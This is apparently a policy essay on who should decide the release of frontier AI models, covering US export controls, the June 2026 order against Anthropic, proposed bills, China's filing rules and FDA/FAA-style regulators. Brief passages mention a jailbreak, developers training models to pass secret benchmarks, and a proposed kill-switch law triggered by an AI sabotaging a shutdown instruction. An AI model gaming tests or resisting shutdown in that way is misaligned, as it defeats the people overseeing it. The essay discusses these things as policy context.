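On 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order had called for. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first. CyberScoop reported that it was already receiving intelligence on vulnerabilities. This gives the executive an advantage, because a model that finds flaws becomes less dangerous as people repair them. By speeding up the repairs, the executive can shorten the wait before the model is deployed.

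Sources disagree about whether Gold Eagle does more than this. Constantin cites a CNBC report that the government was using the programme to decide which organisations could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. The White House says participation is voluntary. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) treats Gold Eagle as separate from the framework for reviewing models. The order supports the law firm's reading, because it covers the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners in different sections. But mostly the same agencies are responsible for both, so officials may well handle them together.

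The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline for the framework for reviewing models, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

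The Next Web reports that the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, and that the White House chose to withhold the framework itself although it is not classified. Keeping the exact tests secret is justified because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which skills worry the government most. Those risks do not justify withholding how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can contest it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

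Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and excludes open models. Review before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall their weights once they are published, though the exclusion makes sense if today's open models are less capable than closed ones.

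### Licensing or cooperation

Critics call the result licensing. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who described "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do, because after 12 June every developer knew what could happen to a company that refused a request. The White House says that companies decide on their own releases and that any testing or meetings are voluntary.

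The White House is right that OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 in June without permission. The company had also been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order, so fear of export controls may not fully explain why it cooperated.

The critics are closer to the truth, because the review is hardly voluntary in practice. By the government's own account, officials asked Anthropic to pause, Anthropic declined, and the export controls followed. Kessler, who is in charge of the penalties, told the House committee in July that the export control bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignored the process in the June order.

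The executive's power is perhaps best described as a veto that it can use when it chooses. This may be worse for a developer than a licensing system, because an applicant for a licence can normally find out the criteria and challenge a refusal in court, while a developer that receives an informal request has no refusal to challenge. Within a week of the June order, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad discretion and was an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

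### Export control law

It is uncertain whether the veto would survive in court. Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the regulations under that Act allow Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported capabilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign militaries, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country. The controls therefore cover people who pose no obvious military intelligence risk, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable 5.

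A more basic problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the rules to such access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

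Commerce could reply that selling access to a model slowly hands over the technology, because a rival model can be trained on its answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version that programmers write, counts as an export. The rules do not treat the compiled version, which a computer runs, the same way, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distillation may likewise not be enough to make selling access an export.

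Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument for the government. Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the model from giving them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

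Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later. Members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler said an is-informed letter doesn't need the interagency review that an ordinary licence application receives. That makes the letters fast, but it also means the departments of State, Defense and Energy don't have to check the reasoning.

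Export law is weakest for open-weight models, whose release is hardest to reverse. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the rules generally don't cover software that its developer has published without restrictions, so the government generally cannot use them to stop the release of free and open-source software. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions. The executive's main emergency power and its new review framework therefore both leave out open-weight models.

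### The Defense Production Act and other powers

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which Congress has defined broadly. The Institute for Law & AI describes several ways a president could apply it to AI. The best tested is the power to demand information. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, to make developers report on the training, security and safety testing of powerful models.

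The Act also allows the president to allocate materials and services and to decide which contracts companies must fulfil first. In theory, a president could use these powers as a de facto licensing system, by reserving scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions or ordering other developers to put different work ahead of their most dangerous models. The Institute thinks this is unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Biden administration used the Act to speed up the production of medical supplies during the pandemic, but did not use the allocation power.

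A less dramatic provision of the Defense Production Act may be more useful. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, and a company that acts under one has a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Laboratories that want to slow down together but fear competition law could ask for such an agreement, though it would not bind a laboratory that refused to join. The Act's powers also lapse unless Congress keeps extending them, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

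Another candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. It covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners than export law does, and sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using it against "informational materials", and a language model's answers arguably fall into that category.

The executive can also decide what the government buys. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on military use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Losing government contracts hurts a developer but does not stop anyone else from using its model.

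Each of these laws gives a president only indirect power over a model's release, through foreigners, factories or contracts. Congress wrote none of them to let a president decide that a model is too dangerous for Americans to use. An executive that relies on them can probably act quickly against a closed model with many foreign users, but would have much less power over a model that its developer offered only to Americans.

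### China's filing rules

China explicitly gives the executive a role before release. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if it offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people. This covers most general-purpose chatbots. The procedure is officially called filing, but in practice it works as approval, because a company cannot open the service to the public until officials have reviewed and accepted its application.

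The company does much of the testing itself. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must answer at least 90 per cent of a random sample acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The company submits its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which examines them before the national office does. The regulator publishes a list of services that have completed the process, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

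A Chinese developer therefore knows more about what its government wants than an American one does. It can read the standard, prepare for the tests and see which competitors have passed. The US executive could publish a similar procedure without giving up its classified benchmarks.

However, the first group of risks in the Chinese standard consists of violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, and many of the others also concern what a model says. A government that approves models before release can use the same procedure to control speech as well as to prevent cyberattacks, even if it publishes the rules. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese developer could run a model as capable as Mythos internally without filing anything under them.

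## The case for the legislature

Most of the people a dangerous release could harm have no contract with the developer and no influence over the officials who might stop it, but they can usually vote for a member of a legislature. When a decision imposes a grave risk on everyone, approval by an elected assembly comes closer to everyone's consent than approval by a company or a minister.

A legislature also contains people who disagree. One member may represent a hospital that wants to use a model to find flaws in its software, another a water company that fears criminals will use the same model first, and a third the town where the developer has its headquarters. A minister can consult all three, or only the one that lobbies most effectively. In a legislature, their representatives can question each other's evidence in public, propose amendments and demand a recorded vote. The Center for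 American Progress points out that, without public rules, the White House could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. Democrats in Congress would probably notice if a bill setting the rules for early access allowed this.

A statute also lasts longer than an executive order. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI after returning to office, and a later president could do the same to the June 2026 order. A few weeks before the June order, Frazier (2026) warned in *The End of the AI Binary* that executive action on AI might lack durability and clear legal authority. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that a good AI law would achieve little if the Commerce Department could still bypass it with private letters like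 the one it sent Anthropic. They want Congress to hold export controls on AI to the same standards as the rest of the law.

Congress answers only to American voters, but an American model poses much the same risk to a patient in a Canadian hospital as to one in Ohio. Some evidence about a particular model will also be secret, so members could discuss it only in closed session. Open debate is therefore a stronger reason to have a legislature set the general standard than to have it judge a single model.

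### Three designs

A legislature could vote on each model. Congress did something similar with an app in 2024, when it passed a law that banned TikTok by name unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and Americans went on using the app. Even when a legislature votes on a single product, it relies on the executive to enforce the decision.

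Frontier models would be harder to vote on than TikTok. Legislators had argued about the app for years, whereas developers release several models a year and change the safeguards between versions. A vote on Fable 5 would have required legislators to judge how well its classifiers worked, and different classifiers a month later might have justified a different vote. Legislative votes make most sense for rare, irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of an exceptionally capable model.

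Alternatively, the legislature could vote on classes of capability and delegate the individual cases. It might decide, for example, whether developers may release models that can break into well-defended networks without human help, to whom, and on what evidence. A department or regulator would then decide whether a particular model belonged to that class and met the conditions. Elected members would still decide how much risk is acceptable, while people who know how to test models would do the testing. The class would be hard to describe, because developers will release models that fall just outside a description that is too narrow, and a description that is too vague will leave the decision to the official who interprets it.

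Under the remaining design, the executive or a regulator decides and the legislature can override the decision. The Center for American Progress suggests giving Congress this power over any executive restriction on a model, whatever law the executive relied on, along with mandatory disclosure and court review. An override takes legislators much less work, because they need to consider only the decisions they object to. But the power it gives them depends on the number of votes required.

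### Counting the votes

Suppose that all 435 representatives and 100 senators attend, and that special rules guarantee a vote. (Without such rules, 41 senators can usually block a measure by refusing to end debate.)

If releasing a model requires an act of Congress, both chambers have to pass the act, so a majority of either one (218 representatives or 51 senators) can block the release. The 51 senators could do so even if the president and the other 484 members of Congress wanted the model released.

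If a release goes ahead unless Congress disapproves, majorities in both chambers can pass a disapproval, but a president who wants the model released will veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. The president therefore prevails with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. With those 34 senators, the release would go ahead even if the other 501 of the 535 members of Congress voted against it.

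The same numbers apply when Congress wants to overturn a ban. If the Commerce Department had kept its June order in place with the president's support, Congress would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to restore access to Fable 5. An override procedure favours the president whether Congress wants to block a model or restore access to it. Congress could reverse that advantage by making any emergency restriction expire after a fixed period unless both chambers approved it. With a 30-day limit, though, Congress would not have voted on the June order, because the department withdrew it after 18 days.

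### *INS v. Chadha* and arms sales

Congress once had an easier way to overrule the executive, called the legislative veto. Starting in the 1930s, Congress passed many statutes that gave the executive a power but let one or both chambers cancel a particular use of it without the president's signature.

In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The immigration statute allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without a debate or a recorded vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House had no power to do this. The Court reasoned that the House's action was legislation because it changed people's legal rights, so both chambers had to pass it and the president had to have the chance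 to veto it. Justice Byron White, dissenting, wrote that the ruling would also invalidate nearly 200 other statutory provisions.

The ruling did not affect requirements for congressional approval, because an approval passed by both chambers and signed by the president is an ordinary law. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out soon afterwards that Congress could use such requirements to recreate the old veto. If an executive decision has no force until Congress approves it, either chamber can block it by voting no. But Congress must then vote on every decision it wants to take effect.

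Arms sales show how the weaker procedure works. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president must notify Congress of large sales, normally 30 days in advance. At first, Congress could block a sale with a resolution of both chambers that the president could not veto. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The new procedure was tested within months. In May 1986, the Senate voted 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62 against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution. The Senate's vote to override him, 66 to 34, was one short of the required two-thirds.

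In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency, which let it skip the waiting period for 22 arms sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions of disapproval, and Trump vetoed them all. No override attempt got more than 46 votes in the Senate.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, but it does have some influence, as Reagan's concession on the Stingers suggests. The State Department also usually shows large sales to senior members of the foreign affairs committees before giving formal notice, and their objections have delayed or changed some of them. But this is a custom, and administrations have sometimes gone ahead anyway. A similar procedure for AI models would probably give Congress some bargaining power but leave the final decision to the president.

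### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

British reproductive medicine shows how a legislature can vote on a class of cases and delegate the rest. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, have a few genes of their own. Children inherit these genes from their mothers, and faults in them can cause muscle weakness, blindness, organ failure and early death. Doctors can help a mother avoid passing on the faults by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child gets about 0.1 per cent of its DNA from the donor, and a daughter can pass that DNA on to her own children. The decision to allow the procedure therefore affects people who cannot consent to it, including future generations.

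British law prohibited the treatment. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers a power to permit it by regulation, provided both Houses approved. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the independent regulator of fertility clinics, then assembled a panel of scientists, which reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but asked for further experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, concluded in 2012 that using the techniques would be ethical if research showed they were acceptably safe and effective.

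Before Parliament voted, the HFEA and the Department of Health both consulted the public. In 2012 the HFEA held workshops and open meetings, commissioned a survey and invited written responses. It reported general support for the treatment under strict regulation. The Department of Health consulted on the draft regulations in 2014.

The House of Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, in a free vote, in which the parties did not tell their members how to vote. Opponents said that the safety evidence was incomplete and that Parliament was crossing a line by allowing heritable genetic changes. Three weeks later, the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against delaying the regulations until a joint committee had examined them, and then approved them.

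Parliament left decisions about individual patients to the regulator, the HFEA. Under the regulations, a clinic needs a licence for the treatment, and the HFEA must approve each case separately after finding a significant risk of serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA waited for a fourth scientific review before allowing cautious use in December 2016, and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017. In July 2025, doctors there reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight babies, all healthy at birth. Some carried a little of their mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA, at levels well below those that usually cause disease, and the doctors are continuing to monitor them.

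Parliament settled the moral question in public, with the opponents present, and the HFEA then decided each family's case. The regulator could also be more cautious than Parliament required. This case strongly supports combining legislation with delegation, but conditions were unusually favourable. The government supported the change, and the HFEA already had more than twenty years' experience. The technique changed little between 2008 and 2015, whereas many generations of frontier models would have been replaced in that time. The treatment also remained illegal while Parliament waited, so the delay harmed the families who wanted it. If developers could release models during such a wait, the delay would harm outsiders instead.

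A legislature can also settle such a question with much less care. In December 2015, Congress added a clause to a spending act that barred the FDA from considering applications to make heritable changes to human embryos. The clause blocked mitochondrial donation in the United States with little public debate, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff case

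Court rulings are another reason for the legislature to decide. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. Vague wording in an old statute isn't enough, because Congress would be unlikely to grant such a power in passing.

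The Court considered a broad claim of this kind in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. On 20 February 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the Act did not authorise the tariffs.

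The six justices disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine was needed. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. They thought it significant that no president had used the Act for tariffs in half a century, and they said the doctrine applied to emergency statutes too. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson considered it unnecessary because the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. All six agreed that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax.

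The case does not make the June order against Anthropic unlawful. Taxation is a core power of Congress, while the export statutes explicitly give the executive power over exports. But the order was also unprecedented, which would count against it with the three justices who relied on the doctrine. Three votes are not a majority, so a challenger would probably do better to argue that using a model over the internet is not an "export" in the ordinary sense.

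The doctrine also affects how Congress should write a new law. An instruction to "ensure that AI is safe" might not give an agency the authority to withhold a model from millions of users. If Congress wants somebody to have that power, it should grant it explicitly in the statute.

Frazier relies on an older case, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Frazier argues that Congress has held many hearings on AI since 2022 and chosen not to require vetting before release, and that this inaction does not invite the president to act. This argument goes too far, because Jackson also wrote that when Congress has not taken a position, its inertia may "enable, if not invite" the president to act. A Congress that wants to limit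 the president therefore has good reason to pass a statute.

### Three bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced that September, comes closest to licensing. The developer of any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. Deploying such a system without complying would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The rule would cover open-weight releases, which export controls mostly do not cover, but not a developer's internal use.

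However, a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that had done badly on the tests. The department would tell the developer about the risks and recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licensing.

The bill also uses the device that Breyer described. The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress would control which systems were covered, while the department tested the individual models. If Congress failed to vote, the old computing threshold would remain, however poorly it fitted newer models. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

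Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after incidents such as a system's sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Congress would receive a report but would not vote on the order. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

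These limits would give a developer more protection than it had in June, but they would leave large gaps. The secretary could act only after an incident had happened, so the bill would probably not have authorised the order against Anthropic, which concerned a jailbreak that might lead to harm. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in internal training and evaluations. It is unclear whether that argument would have succeeded, because the bill requires one kind of structured testing, red-teaming, to take place in a controlled environment but does not define the other kinds. Lieu introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, according to U.S. Congress records.

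Two other representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June. They wanted comments before introducing it formally, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The draft would let developers release models without permission, but a large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a risk report on each new model by the day of its release. It would also have to hire an outside auditor, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to check its compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate.

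The draft does not clearly let anyone stop a release, though supporters say it does. Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of licensed auditors, says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that if an auditor finds a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general can ask a court to block it. But the draft allows court orders only to ensure compliance with its own provisions, none of which plainly forbids releasing a model that an auditor considers dangerous. A court could more easily intervene if the developer had broken its own published framework. The sponsors should settle this, because it determines whether auditors have any power over a release or can only advise.

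For three years, the draft would override state laws on developing AI models. States could still regulate deployment, so a state legislature might set stricter conditions for release than Congress. The auditing and transparency rules would also expire after three years. Developers would have up to a year to comply, so the rules would be fully in force for about two years. In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill on audits and transparency drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

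### Stalling

None of these proposals has become law. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan herself said after the Hugging Face breach that Congress was "struggling to keep up" with the laboratories, according to *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026).

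The reasons are partly political. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft within ten days. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. After the November elections, Londoño (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the new Congress wanted tougher rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto. The president can veto even a bill that limits presidential control over releases, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto.

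This record is a strong argument against asking Congress to approve each model, and a stronger one against relying on it in an emergency. It is a weaker argument against having Congress vote on classes of capability, because one statute can govern many releases. Parliament, for example, voted once on mitochondrial donation and did not have to vote again for each family. Congress can also commit itself to voting. The arms-sales law lets supporters of a resolution of disapproval force it to the Senate floor even if the committee does not act on it.

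A statute can also set the default rule. Beier and MacCarthy propose licences based on independent audits, with each audit deemed approved after a set time, as happens with mergers under US antitrust law. An agency could then not block a model simply by failing to act on the audit. The rule works better for models that the developer can withdraw than for those released with open weights.

Frazier wants every AI law to have an expiry date, because the risks and the tests will change. Expiry dates force a legislature to review its laws. But if Congress stalled when the auditing rules in the draft Great American AI Act came up for renewal, the largest developers could release new models without the audits. It would be safer to keep the old rules in force until Congress had voted on whether to replace them.

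## The case for an independent regulator

A legislature can write the standard for releasing frontier models, but somebody else has to apply it to each one. If that person is a cabinet secretary, the decision may depend on lobbying, the nearness of an election or whether the president likes the company. The case for an independent regulator is that specialists could apply one published standard to every developer, explain each decision in writing and keep their jobs when the president disagrees with them.

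With a published standard, a developer knows what it must prove before it spends money on a launch. With written reasons, the next developer can see what to fix, and a court has something to review. The June order against Anthropic came with neither. In *Check Before Launch*, a plan from the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) asks whether officials would have issued a similar order if someone had reported a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers about as capable as Fable 5. Nobody outside the administration can say, but if a regulator had decided both cases, outsiders could compare its records of them.

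A president a month before an election might block a model to avoid a bad headline, or approve one because its expected launch is lifting the stock market. A regulator appointed for a fixed term has less to gain from either decision.

An independent regulator is easier to defend if the legislature has already decided how much danger the public must accept, as the UK Parliament did before the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began approving individual cases of mitochondrial donation. If a law simply tells the regulator to keep AI safe, the regulator has to choose the acceptable risk itself, and there is a good objection that unelected experts should not make that choice. The objection is much weaker when the legislature has made it first.

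### How medicines and aircraft get approval

Most plans for an AI regulator borrow from the FDA or from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Neither is strictly independent, because both belong to cabinet departments and the president can dismiss their heads. Their experts' autonomy comes mostly from the procedures they follow.

A company that wants to sell a new drug must prove to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for approval and supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. The FDA has traditionally taken this to mean two convincing trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one with supporting evidence. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to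 decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug would be a major improvement.

The older default still applies to clinical trials. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after sending the FDA its plans, unless the agency orders a halt. The FDA therefore requires less before a few volunteers take a drug under supervision than before millions of patients do. An AI regulator could similarly have 30 days to object before a developer released a model to selected partners, while general release or open weights would need the regulator's approval.

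If the FDA turns a drug down, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The company can run more trials, take the dispute to senior officials or ask for a formal hearing, and finally appeal to a federal court of appeals. The judges check whether the agency followed the law and explained its decision, and they seldom substitute their own view of the science.

The FAA also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets published airworthiness standards, and the FAA must find that it has no unsafe feature. On a large passenger aircraft, any failure that would destroy the plane must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. Certifying a new type of aircraft takes roughly five to nine years. The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate after issuing it, and the holder can appeal to a separate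 body, the National Transportation Safety Board, and then to a court. An emergency order takes effect at once, even if the holder appeals.

Congress could fairly easily apply the same rules on burden of proof, written reasons and appeals to an AI regulator. It could not use the one-in-a-billion figure, because nobody can yet estimate a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe nearly that precisely.

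### Visible harm and unseen delay

An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to face its victims at a congressional hearing, but one who delays a good drug for two years gets much less criticism, because the patients who die waiting rarely know that it could have saved them. Economists have argued since the 1970s that this makes approval agencies too cautious.

Drug reviewers seem more likely to become famous for delaying a harmful drug than for approving a good one early. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's most famous reviewer, is known for delaying thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. After a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, she kept asking for better evidence of its safety until doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. The drug caused these defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress passed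 a stricter drug law in 1962.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year by more than half, and he found little sign that the remaining drugs were any better. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues studied a later reform, under which drug companies paid fees from 1992 that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency worked to deadlines in return. The economists estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that reached the market in this period and later proved unsafe. Sexton gives the more recent example of a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years.

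There is also evidence that looser rules do harm. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs that had reached the market when companies had to show only safety, and by 1984 it had found about 1,050 of 3,443 products ineffective. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and a study led by an FDA scientist estimated that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

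The FDA was probably too slow before 1992, at least with drugs for deadly diseases. It sped up mostly because it got more money for reviewers, which is encouraging for anyone designing an AI regulator. But even that faster pace would be too slow for AI, because a model would often be out of date before a ten-month review ended.

An AI regulator could also face more blame than the FDA does for delays and less for approving something harmful. When Fable 5 disappeared in June, its users noticed that night, and a large developer has the money and the audience to complain about any delay. Attacks are hard to trace to a particular model, so a regulator might escape criticism for having approved the model used in one. An AI regulator could therefore be less cautious than the FDA, at least until investigators traced a catastrophe to a model it had approved.

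### Who could block a release under the 2026 proposals

In 2026, three developers, a think tank and two members of Congress proposed plans for reviewing frontier models. All want an outside reviewer to examine the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen if the reviewer concludes a model is too dangerous to release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compulsory for the most capable models once the agency had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend precautions, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

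Publication would put some pressure on a developer, since customers would read a bad report and lawyers would quote it after an accident. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with new models. Sexton puts the agency's budget at $15 million. Congress could end the reviews without repealing them by cutting that budget and letting the deadlines pass. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, though a model could do badly in the evaluation and still meet this condition.

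The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Obernolte and Trahan draft, would leave reviews to private companies called independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years would have to hire one. Every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safety practices were adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, likes that it keeps technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be obsolete, and expects verifiers to compete on quality. He also found a gap in the bill, because a company that spent far more than $10 billion before it had any revenue would not have to hire a verifier.

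A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development or deployment. The earlier draft had left unclear who would have this power, which now goes to the official who signed the June order. Sexton's main complaint is that neither the verifier nor the government has to decide before a model's release whether to block it. With reviews six months apart, a developer could release a model and replace it between two of them.

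In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal commission. Developers would submit their models to the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expects AI to match the full range of human abilities within a few years. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

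Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that taking part in testing would later become a condition of deployment in the United States. The testing body could block a release only if developers had to pass the tests, not just take them. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom have held senior AI posts in government, worry more about how the body is funded. Credit-rating agencies, which depend on fees from the companies they rate, lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The three would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but would keep industry money away from the people who define "safe". They would also have each company commit funding and access to its models together for several years, so that it could not withdraw either after a bad result.

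Anthropic's full framework (2026) presents legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments as a range of options, and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. The plan nonetheless has a reputation as the toughest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it an "FAA for AI" with the power to block a release from the first day, and Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for legal authority to "block or deter" such deployments.

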